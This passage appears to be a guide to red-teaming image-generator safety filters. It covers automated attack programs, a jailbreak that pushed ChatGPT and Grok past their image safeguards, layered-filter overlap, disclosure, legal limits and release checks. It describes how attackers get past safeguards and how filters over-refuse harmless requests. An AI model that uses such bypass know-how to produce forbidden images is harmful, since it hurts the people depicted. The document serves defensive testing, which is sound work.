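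The harm list turns the company's content rules into things testers can look for. The company has to update it as the product changes. For example, OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 names greater realism as a new risk, because it could make fake pictures of real people more convincing. The list should also include harmful pictures that a user could get by accident.

The team should record the version, the settings, the text of the rules, the number of tries it allowed, and any subject it left out and why. A poor harm list properly defines only nudity, usually because nudity detectors are easy to find.

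### Choosing testers and running manual sessions

The engineers who built a filter know its weak points, but they also share the assumptions behind it. A red team needs people from outside the project, including some who know the slang, symbols and politics of the places where the company sells the product. The company should record each tester's languages, expertise, hours and level of access, because these limit what the results cover. For example, tests run only in English give little evidence of how the filter handles prompts in Hindi.

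The public challenge Adversarial Nibbler (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) recruited testers far more widely than one company usually can. Participants used a simple web page to send prompts to several generators, then reported harmful pictures and described the harm. The organisers wanted prompts that looked innocent, which contain little for a prompt filter to detect.

The first round produced more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and pictures with automatic safety labels, and people labelled about 1,500 of them in detail. The automatic labels marked as safe 14% of the pictures that people considered harmful, so a company relying on those labels alone would have missed them. The 14% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary prompts produce harmful pictures, because the participants were looking for failures. Volunteers also choose subjects that interest them, so a company would still have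 to assign testers to the subjects they neglect.

In a manual session, each tester should work on one subject for a fixed time, perhaps 90 minutes. They should log every attempt as it happens, including refusals and harmless pictures, because the success rate can't be calculated without the failures. In a chat product, the log should also contain the rewritten prompt that reached the generator. When a prompt works, the tester should run it another 20 times, because a prompt that works 19 times out of 20 needs a different repair from one that worked by luck. Screenshots of successful attempts don't show this difference.

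### Automated search

In White Circle's study, the attack program RISE could generate up to 4,000 pictures with each of the three main products. A person could not try that many, but a program can use all of them on variations of one idea.

*ART* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for safe-looking prompts that lead to unsafe pictures. It combines a language model with a vision-language model to learn which prompts do this. The researchers found such failures in popular open generators and published three large datasets for further testing. This testing matters even to a company that expects few attackers, because users who mean no harm can still get disturbing pictures they had no reason to expect.

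When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran the original ART models against their own strict test system, human reviewers confirmed no violations. That system used a recent generator and a very low cut-off for sexual content, so the result shows that ART's original models didn't get past this filter but leaves open how often harmless prompts produce unsafe images on other subjects.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *DREAM* to find prompts that are varied as well as successful. Most earlier programs improve one prompt at a time, while DREAM learns a distribution of prompts that cause trouble for a particular system and can then draw many different examples from it. They report that it beat nine other methods on both success and variety, across a range of generators and filters.

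White Circle later tried 2,048 of DREAM's published prompts on newer products. An automated judge counted 0.8% as successful on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. The prompts came from attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so this was another test of old prompts. A company that wants to know what DREAM can find should train it on the current product.

Measuring the variety of an automated tester's prompts can show how much it has discovered on its own. RPG-RT, a tester from 2025, began with 33 prompts written by people. In White Circle's rerun, the prompts it produced from the same starting point had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for RISE. The successful ones mostly repeated or recombined pieces of the original prompts. When the researchers gave RPG-RT simpler starting prompts, it found nothing, so the original human-written prompts accounted for much of its earlier success.

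A program can also learn to score well with its judge without producing forbidden pictures. One attack that White Circle reran scored 100% with the classifier that guided it but 0% with a judge checked against human labels. Another dropped from 55 successes to 5 on 75 prompts.

People still have to decide whether an unexpected picture is harmful, and Nasr and colleagues found that people could beat language-model defences that automated search could not. The gap between people and automated search may be narrowing for images, since RISE needs only a definition of the forbidden content and three to five one-sentence descriptions of scenes, with no successful attacks to copy. A sensible division of labour is for people to look for new kinds of failure, programs to explore variations on them, and people to confirm what the programs find.

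The log for an automated search should include the starting prompts, the number of pictures requested, the judge, the stopping rule and every failed attempt. If the search program had no successes, the team should try it on a weaker version of the product to check that it works. If it fails there too, it may be broken. Even a program that works may have had too few successes on the real product to learn from.

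### Labelling and triage

Labellers should follow the written policy, work without knowing which version produced a picture, and have a category for borderline cases. White Circle's labellers had three choices, and only "explicit violation" counted as a successful attack. They confirmed 68% of the GPT-Image-2 pictures that its automated judge flagged for nudity, and the judge missed 29% of the violations they found. The team should keep each person's original label as well as the final one, since frequent disagreement may mean that the policy is unclear.

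Triage decides what to repair first. The team should group pictures by the weakness that let them through, because 400 pictures from one trick may need only one repair. It can then estimate how often each weakness will cause harm. Suppose again that a company forbids lighthouses and finds two weaknesses:

| Weakness | Pictures in the red team's log | Expected prompts per day | Success rate | Forbidden pictures per day |
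|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disguised prompt gets past both filters | 400 | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| The generator adds lighthouses to ordinary coastal scenes | 6 | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 |

The second weakness looks minor in the log but would produce far more forbidden pictures. Severity also matters, so a rare failure that produces sexual pictures of a real person should take priority over a common one that produces mild gore.

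How easy an attack is to use also matters, because people who are only joking or experimenting may give up if it takes hours, but not if they can copy one sentence. Infobae, an Argentine news site, describes a Google study of internet users in the United States, Australia and Britain. Among those who admitted making nude pictures with AI, 20% said they had done it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting.

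For each weakness, the team should record the severity, the success rate, the skill an attacker needs, the person responsible for the repair and a deadline. Ranking weaknesses by the number of pictures in the log is poor triage because that number mostly reflects where the testers spent their time.

### A repair that was too narrow

Mindgard, a British company that sells red-teaming, reported a weakness in ChatGPT that remained after at least one attempted fix. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, its researchers examined a prompt in early May 2026 that was going viral for its uncanny pictures. After they changed a word or two, ChatGPT produced realistic pictures of severe injuries and sexual violence, although the prompt asked for neither.

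Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a republished BBC report, describes how Mindgard sent OpenAI its findings in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got round the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added safeguards against such prompts, but with more small changes the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. In July, Mindgard said it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix.

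The BBC saw some of the pictures and how the researchers had prompted ChatGPT, so there is good evidence that the weakness existed. It is less clear how much the repairs helped, because neither account gives a success rate or a number of tries. Even a repair that cut the success rate from 50% to 5% would leave variants that sometimes worked. Mindgard suspects that OpenAI had added only a simple classifier, but OpenAI has not described the change. Mindgard also has a commercial reason to stress failures, since it sells this kind of testing.

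The same counting problem arose when Mindgard reported that the prompt worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI. In Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), reporters who tried the prompt received repeated refusals. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts could be right, because a prompt that works one time in ten will fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

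Blocking the reported wording is a reasonable emergency measure, but engineers should then find out why each safeguard failed. In Mindgard's case, the pictures were plainly violent or sexual, so an image checker that recognised them would have stopped them however the prompt was worded. The repair record should therefore name the component at fault, the cause and the exact change.

The team should retest the repair as it would a retrained filter, comparing the old and new versions on fresh variants and similar harmless prompts. Somebody who didn't design the repair should write the variants. A single refusal of the reported prompt isn't enough to close the case. After the retest, the team can add the old prompts to a test that runs with every update, and pass some of the failures to the engineers who retrain the filters.

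### When a newer model does worse

A company also has to repeat the tests when it replaces the generator, because a repair that worked on the old model may not work on the new one. White Circle published its study of RISE in September 2026 and then tested newer models from Google and OpenAI. EURweb, an American news site citing Startup Fortune, gives the success rates for nudity:

| Company | Older model | Newer model |
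|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

The rates are shares of prompts, not pictures. RISE requests three pictures for each prompt and counts the prompt as successful if at least one picture breaks the nudity rule. On Nano Banana 2.1, 20.7% of prompts succeeded, so the share of pictures that broke the rule is between 6.9%, if each successful prompt produced one such picture, and 20.7%, if each produced three.

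The original study's published rates also cover only the second stage of the attack, after RISE had already found approaches that worked. RISE used its first 2,500 pictures on each product to search for general approaches, then another 1,500 to exploit the best five. On GPT-Image-2, people confirmed successes for 1.5% of prompts in the first stage and 3.3% in the second. Across both stages, roughly one prompt succeeded for every 140 pictures requested.

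The rise between versions may be smaller than it looks. For the older models, the rates in the table count only successes that people confirmed. The automated judge's rates, before that check, were 15.8% for Nano Banana 2 and 5.1% for GPT-Image-2. EURweb says that White Circle judged the pictures by criteria calibrated against human reviewers, so people may not have confirmed each success on the newer models. If they didn't, the fair comparisons are 15.8% with 20.7% and 5.1% with 7.8%, which would mean that both rates rose but neither doubled.

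Luck in the search is another possible cause. The second stage allowed at most 500 prompts per product. If each were an independent test, the increases in the table would be too large to be chance. But all the prompts came from five approaches, so one lucky discovery could raise the whole rate. The study mentions repeated searches only on its local test system. White Circle may also have started its search on the newer models with approaches that had worked on the older ones, which the original study describes as possible. Running the search several times on both versions, from the same starting point, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

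OpenAI's own test found no such rise. On its set of sexual prompts, forbidden pictures reached the user for 1.04% of prompts with Flare and 2.07% with Images 2.0. These percentages would fit two and four pictures from a set of 193 prompts, too few to show a difference in either direction. Both tests could be accurate, because OpenAI's prompts were fixed and RISE adapts. A company that ran only the fixed test could miss a real decline in safety.

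Nobody has established why the newer models did worse. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports White Circle's suggestions that more capable models may follow unusual instructions better, or that the companies may have put more effort into new abilities than into safeguards. The first suggestion fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that better generators produced risky pictures for more of their prompts, but there is no direct evidence for either. A change in the moderation filters could also explain the rise. White Circle sells AI security and could profit from the independent testing it wants governments to require, so a replication by someone else would be valuable.

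A comparison of nudity rates alone can also give a misleading picture of a product. The original study tested four other subjects:

| Subject | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues estimated most of the rates below the first row by multiplying the judge's rate by the share of flagged pictures that people confirmed in a sample. People also agreed less on these subjects. On the DALL·E 3 pictures, their kappa ranged from 0.24 for hate to 0.38 for self-injury, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity across products. Even so, GPT-Image-2 was the strongest of the three on nudity but far from safe on hate or violence.

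### Disclosure

A company needs to make it easy for outsiders to report a weakness. It should publish a contact address, have a person answer within a few days, try to reproduce the failure and tell the reporter what it found. It should also give written permission for good-faith testing. OpenAI's policies, for example, forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, so an honest researcher who tests them without permission may be breaking the rules.

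Researchers have to decide how long to wait before publishing. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes an earlier weakness that let users make sexualised pictures of real people. Mindgard found it on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published 22 days later, on 19 February. With Grok, it waited 32 days and again received only an automated reply. Software security researchers often allow 90 days, though a company can usually change a filter faster than its customers can install a software update. OpenAI said it had fixed the January weakness, but Mindgard showed the BBC a new picture made using another method.

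They must also decide what to publish. White Circle is withholding its prompts, its successful approaches and the unsafe pictures, but it plans to release the code that searches for them. Infobae reports that White Circle wants developers to reproduce the tests and strengthen their safeguards. Attackers could also use the code to find new prompts after a company had blocked the old ones. Giving the code to affected companies first would reduce that risk. Infobae says that White Circle shared its results with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts, but researchers without such contacts can't rely on this route.

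Each case needs a timeline showing when the report arrived, who answered, when the company reproduced the problem, what it changed and whether the reporter could still bypass the safeguards. After release, someone should also watch for prompts spreading online. The prompt in Mindgard's case was already public before the researchers changed it, so OpenAI's own staff could have tested variants first.

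### Testers' welfare

Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the ChatGPT weakness, told the BBC that the pictures left him "shaken, and in tears". Labellers face the same material, often for longer. To check its judge on subjects other than nudity, White Circle had three people label each of 433 pictures, for a total of 1,299 viewings. If two people labelled each picture and a third saw only the ones they disagreed on, the total would fall to about 1,000, assuming they disagreed on 30%. A manager would have to weigh those 300 or so fewer viewings against the value of a third opinion on every picture.

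Some simple protections that content moderators already use also suit red teams. The labelling tool can show pictures small, blurred and in grey until the viewer chooses to see more. Testers should be able to refuse a subject without giving a reason or losing pay. They should also have short sessions, other work in between and access to a counsellor who understands the job. The company should record hours of exposure by subject and whether it honoured requests to stop, but keep health information out of the test log. It is a bad sign if the same two people always take the worst material because they seem able to cope.

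### The legal bar on child abuse images

A red team must not try to produce sexual pictures of children. In Britain and the United States, making or possessing realistic images of this kind can be a serious crime even if a computer generated them, and calling the work a safety test doesn't make it lawful. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios he suspected that more testing of the jailbreak would turn up material that would bring police to the tester's door.

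The need for testing is nevertheless growing. Watson reports that in the first half of 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 6,310 AI-generated images that were illegal under British law, about 40% more than in all of 2025. The charity wants developers to test new models thoroughly for this kind of misuse before release, but most of them can't lawfully do this by generating such images.

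In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to get round this problem. It would let ministers authorise chosen organisations, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, to test whether a model can produce abuse images. The proposal does not protect a company that only intends to apply for authorisation. Before any such test, a company's lawyers need to confirm with the government that the scheme is in operation and that the authorisation names the company and covers the people, equipment and storage involved. A British authorisation would not protect staff working in another country.

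Companies without authorisation can still test parts of the system, though these tests don't show what the complete system would draw. They can disconnect the generator and use a set of lawyer-approved prompts to check whether the prompt filter refuses requests. They can also check that the age classifier recognises children in ordinary, lawful photographs. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, dated 16 November 2026, announces a tool for detecting abuse images and practical resources for developers. The tool may help companies that can't collect examples themselves.

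Testers who try to generate adult nudity also need a stopping rule, because a generator may make a person look younger than the prompt specified. They should specify adults in every prompt and stop at once if an apparent child appears in a sexual picture. They shouldn't rerun the prompt, copy the picture or send it to a colleague for a second opinion. A lawyer should write the reporting procedure before the first session. In the United States, online service providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

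Testing for fake nudes of real people needs limits too, since making one can harm the person and is a crime in some places. Testers should use the faces of adults who have given written consent and delete the pictures on an agreed date.

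## Combining the layers and deciding whether to release

A red team can measure how often the whole product fails, but a company also needs to know how much each layer contributes. The earlier figure of 1 in 100 for two filters that each miss 10% of attacks holds only if their mistakes are independent. If both miss the same 10%, the second filter adds nothing. The general rule is:

share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those misses that the second also misses

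The second factor is 10% for independent filters and 100% for filters that fail on the same inputs. An attacker pushes it towards 100% by keeping only the prompts that get past both filters.

### Measuring the overlap

To measure the overlap, testers switch off blocking, generate a picture for every test prompt and label the forbidden pictures. They then record which layers would have stopped each picture. If the prompt filter were allowed to block prompts, those prompts would produce no pictures, and testers couldn't tell whether the image checker would have caught them.

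OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 reports a test in which 3,112 prompts designed to break the rules produced 685 forbidden pictures.

| | Prompt layer caught it | Prompt layer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The image layer missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were independent, 2.9% of the pictures, or about 20, would have got past both layers. In the test, 27 did, or 3.9%. The overlap is small, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 20 such tests.

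When a company chooses a second layer, the number of forbidden pictures that both layers miss matters more than the second layer's own accuracy. Suppose an image checker misses 100 of 1,000 forbidden pictures. Prompt filter A catches 900 of the 1,000, but 20 of the 100 that the checker missed. Prompt filter B catches 500 of the 1,000, but 50 of those 100. With filter A, 80 pictures get past both layers, compared with 50 for filter B, so the less accurate filter is the better addition.

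OpenAI ran the same prompts through the product's thinking mode, most of them more than once. The two layers together missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures, about three times the ordinary mode's rate. Yet a forbidden picture got through in only 0.84% of attempts, almost the same as the ordinary mode's 0.87%. This is because the thinking mode drew a forbidden picture in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode, as OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures.

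After that training, the prompt layer's detection rate fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, probably because the training removed the easy cases and left the filters with the hard ones. Multiplying the new generator's 6.7% by the old filters' 3.9% would have predicted a failure rate of 0.26%, less than a third of the real one. A company that improves one layer therefore has to measure the others again.

An automated judge decided which pictures were forbidden, by consensus over ten judgements. The table leaves out any forbidden picture that the judge and both layers all missed, so the real overlap could be larger. The prompts were also fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker would concentrate on whatever the 27 missed pictures have in common.

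### Layers that examine different evidence

Layers are less likely to fail together if they examine different things.

| Layer | What it examines | An attack it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | The user's words | Harmless words for a forbidden scene |
| Embedding filter | The text encoder's output | Harmless words for a forbidden scene |
| Image checker | The finished picture | A small detail or an unfamiliar style |
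| Account history | Many requests over time | A prompt that the attacker perfected on another model |

The first two rows share a weakness, so adding an embedding filter to a good prompt filter may help less than adding an image checker. Layers can also share a weakness when they examine different things. In Images 2.5, OpenAI uses one safety model to check both the generator's inputs and the pictures it produces. If that model doesn't recognise an extremist symbol, it may miss the symbol in both an uploaded picture and the generated one.

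Layers that examine different evidence tend to block different harmless requests, so together they block more of them than layers that examine the same evidence.

### One pair of checkers against five attacks

JailbreakDiffBench, the benchmark from Jin and colleagues, tests prompt checkers and image checkers separately, then tests one pair together. The researchers ran 12 prompt checkers on 10,000 harmless prompts and 5,750 harmful ones, including 2,000 from MMA-Diffusion. The harmless prompts came from real users of Stable Diffusion, so the false positive rates are more believable than rates measured on photo captions.

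| Prompt checker | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| Azure's moderation service | 32.4% | 0.24% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 43.8% | 0.14% |
| DistilBERT, a small classifier | 63.5% | 2.2% |
| Google's moderation service | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples in its instructions | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% |
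| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |

GPT-4o caught more harmful prompts than any of the others, but it also blocked more than half of the harmless ones, which would make it unusable in a product. OpenAI's moderation service had the highest AUROC of the 12 tested, at 0.933, so lowering its cut-off would catch many more harmful prompts than the 43.8% in the table.

In the combined test, Jin and colleagues checked prompts with GPT-4o-mini and pictures with the Multihead Detector. They ran five attacks on seven open generators. The ranges give the lowest and highest results across the generators.

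| Attack | Prompts that passed both checks | Forbidden pictures confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 6.75–8.25% | 6.25–8.25% |
| DACA | 54.00–58.50% | 4.25–8.00% |
| PGJ | 49.75–52.25% | 1.25–5.50% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.25–5.25% | 4.00–5.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50–0.75% | 0–0.50% |

The two checks worked well together against Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts contain meaningless strings, probably in large part because Jin and colleagues had instructed GPT-4o-mini to flag such strings. DACA and PGJ use a language model to write fluent prompts, and more than half of these passed both checks. Most of the resulting pictures were harmless, and the image checker correctly accepted those.

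Jin and colleagues report combined results for only this pair, so the benchmark can't show which combination works best. They also give no success rates with one of the checkers removed, so it's unclear how much the two overlap in what they catch. When the image checkers were tested separately, GPT-4o caught far more forbidden pictures than the Multihead Detector. It might make a better second layer, but a company would have to test that pair itself. Jin and colleagues also leave closed products and picture editing to future work.

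### What makers report about their own systems

On the outside testers' difficult conversations with GPT-4o, adding chat refusals to the filters on the prompt and the picture gained a little safety but blocked many more permitted requests. The March 2025 addendum from OpenAI shows a similar pattern in other tests:

| Test conversations | Outcomes that broke no rule | Permitted requests fulfilled |
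|---|---|---|
| Written by a program, all subjects | 96.9% → 97.5% | 89.9% → 83.0% |
| Sexual, from outside testers | 97.1% → 97.9% | 91.2% → 88.4% |
| Sexual, written by a program | 99.0% → 99.2% | 87.5% → 85.9% |

The arrows show the effect of adding chat refusals. For the outside testers' 364 sexual conversations, the safety gain is about three conversations. A company could reasonably decide that this layer's drawbacks outweigh its benefit for sexual content, or that the layer should refuse only in the clearest cases.

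The addendum has no scores with every layer switched off, but the Images 2.0 card has them for safety. Without the filters, 22.0% of the test prompts would have resulted in the user seeing a forbidden image, compared with 0.87% with the filters on. Neither that card nor the newer one for Images 2.5 gives a rate for wrongly refused requests, so a buyer can't tell how much the current safeguards hinder ordinary users.

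The newer card also reports a failure rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0, nearly twice the earlier card's figure for the same product. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The prompts, the judge or the safeguards may have changed.

Some of the scores by subject are based on very few prompts. Images 2.5 let through no forbidden pictures about extremism, but the percentages in that row are consistent with a set of 39 prompts. With zero failures in 39 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

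OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the prompts, built the judge and published the results. It acknowledges that the automatic labels may contain errors. The scores are useful for comparing versions tested together, but they can't show whether OpenAI's product is safer than Google's, because each company sets its own rules and tests. A buyer would need an outsider to run the same test on both, as White Circle did with RISE.

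### Accounts, limits and uploaded photographs

Filters check one request at a time, but an attacker usually needs many, so a daily limit slows the attack. White Circle generated roughly 140 pictures for each successful prompt on GPT-Image-2. At that rate, an account limited to 50 pictures a day would need almost three days for each success, though an attacker with ten such accounts would need only a few hours.

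Account history provides stronger evidence. Suppose the filters block 1% of an ordinary user's requests and 30% of an attacker's, and the company reviews any account with at least three blocks in 20 requests. If the blocks are independent, this rule flags about 96% of attackers and 0.1% of ordinary users, which is still about 1,000 of every million ordinary accounts.

False alarms aren't independent, though. A medical illustrator may trigger the same filter all day, so a person should review the account before the company closes it. The rule would also miss attackers who test prompts on their own copy of the generator, because they submit only the prompts that worked there.

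OpenAI bans or suspends accounts for some of the most serious misuse. When an uploaded picture matches known child sexual abuse material, the company rejects the picture, reports it and bans the account. It also suspends some accounts that repeatedly seek help with biological weapons.

Uploaded photographs need stricter rules, because the person in the picture is real and may not know about the edit. A harmless photograph and a mild instruction can combine into a harmful request, so Images 2.5 checks the photograph and the prompt together.

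When GPT-4o image generation launched, OpenAI didn't allow edits to realistic photographs of children. It enforced the rule with a classifier tuned to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, the classifier recognised 97% of the 1,113 photographs of children, missing about 33, but correctly labelled only 78% of the photographs of adults. OpenAI accepted that many adults would be unable to edit their own photographs because it wanted to protect children.

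### Open models with no layers

Many open models have none of these protections. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), from the European non-profit AI Forensics, tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, which are small apps hosted on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Seven of the nine complied when given an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to undress them.

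One request per model is too few to estimate a success rate, and the two models that didn't comply might have complied on another try. But the other models complied without a jailbreak. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking the finished image.

The researchers also set up Spaces that recorded requests without producing pictures. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, these received more than 1,000 prompts in seven days. AI Forensics classed 73% as sexual, and 83% of those, or about 61% of all prompts, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The share would probably be much lower in a mainstream chat product, because people looking for an unguarded tool may be more likely to find such a Space.

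A hosting platform could add the missing layer itself. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such pictures, and it found several that could. A model's description is a poor substitute for testing. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, 2026) identifies models that seemed harmless until systematic testing exposed unsafe behaviour.

### What the EU ban asks of providers

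Since 2 December 2026, a provider in the European Union that releases an image generator without adequate safeguards may be breaking the law (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The new article, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), bans systems that generate or alter realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A second provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

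Read literally, the quoted words could cover any capable generator. The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrow the ban on providers to systems that are intended to make such material, or for which the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the test in the same way.

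The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, restricting use and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material. The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs test results as well as a list of filters, but the recitals set no maximum success rate for attacks.

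Providers must also account for foreseeable ways around the safeguards that don't require "significant technical modification". This probably includes ordinary jailbreaks, since they only involve rewording a prompt. It is less clear whether deleting the image checker from a downloaded model is a significant modification. When someone observes or reports a way around the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective action, taking into account how it released the system. A company is therefore taking a legal risk if it answers reports of sexualised pictures of real people with an automated reply and doesn't fix the problem.

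The rule on intimate pictures doesn't cover cartoons, nudes of unidentifiable people, or pictures made with valid consent. The recitals also leave room for red-teaming on child abuse material, but only where national law provides a defence, so a red team still needs legal checks.

The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can also go to court. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the meaning of "adequate" may become clearer.

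### A release checklist

The company should set a maximum failure rate for each subject before it sees the results, then compare that limit with the highest plausible failure rate, which can be well above the measured one. If 2 of 500 attacks succeed, the measured rate is 0.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.3%. The product would then fail a 1% limit and need either a larger test or a repair.

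A company can limit a release instead of cancelling it, either by holding back the riskiest feature, as OpenAI did with photographs of children, or by starting with a small group of users. These options don't work for open weights, because the company can't recall them and most account measures and filters no longer apply. The company should test an open-weight model with every removable safeguard switched off.

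| Requirement | Evidence required | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are clear | A written policy with borderline examples, and agreement scores from people who applied it | A list of subject names |
| The product withstands an informed attacker | Success rates for each subject from adaptive attacks by people and programs, with the number of tries | A low rate on published prompts |
| The scores are reliable | The judge's error rates against human labels on this generator's pictures | The judge's overall accuracy |
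| The layers work together | A table of joint misses, measured with blocking switched off | Each filter's separate detection rate |
| Ordinary users can work | False refusal rates on real prompts, including specialist and non-English ones | A test on photo captions |
| Picture quality has survived | Human checks and question-based scores on ordinary pictures | FID alone |
| Uploaded photographs are safe to edit | Tests of photographs and instructions together, using consenting adults, plus the age classifier's error rates | Results from text prompts |
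| Accounts are under watch | A trial showing how many attackers and ordinary users the rule flags, and how fast staff respond | A clause in the terms of use |
| Known weaknesses are closed | A repair record and a retest on fresh variants by someone who didn't design the repair | One refusal of the reported prompt |
| The release is lawful | A lawyer's written review for each market, with the test results that support it | A supplier's assurance |
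| Somebody can stop the product | A timed drill in which staff switch off a feature and restore the previous version | A name on an organisation chart |
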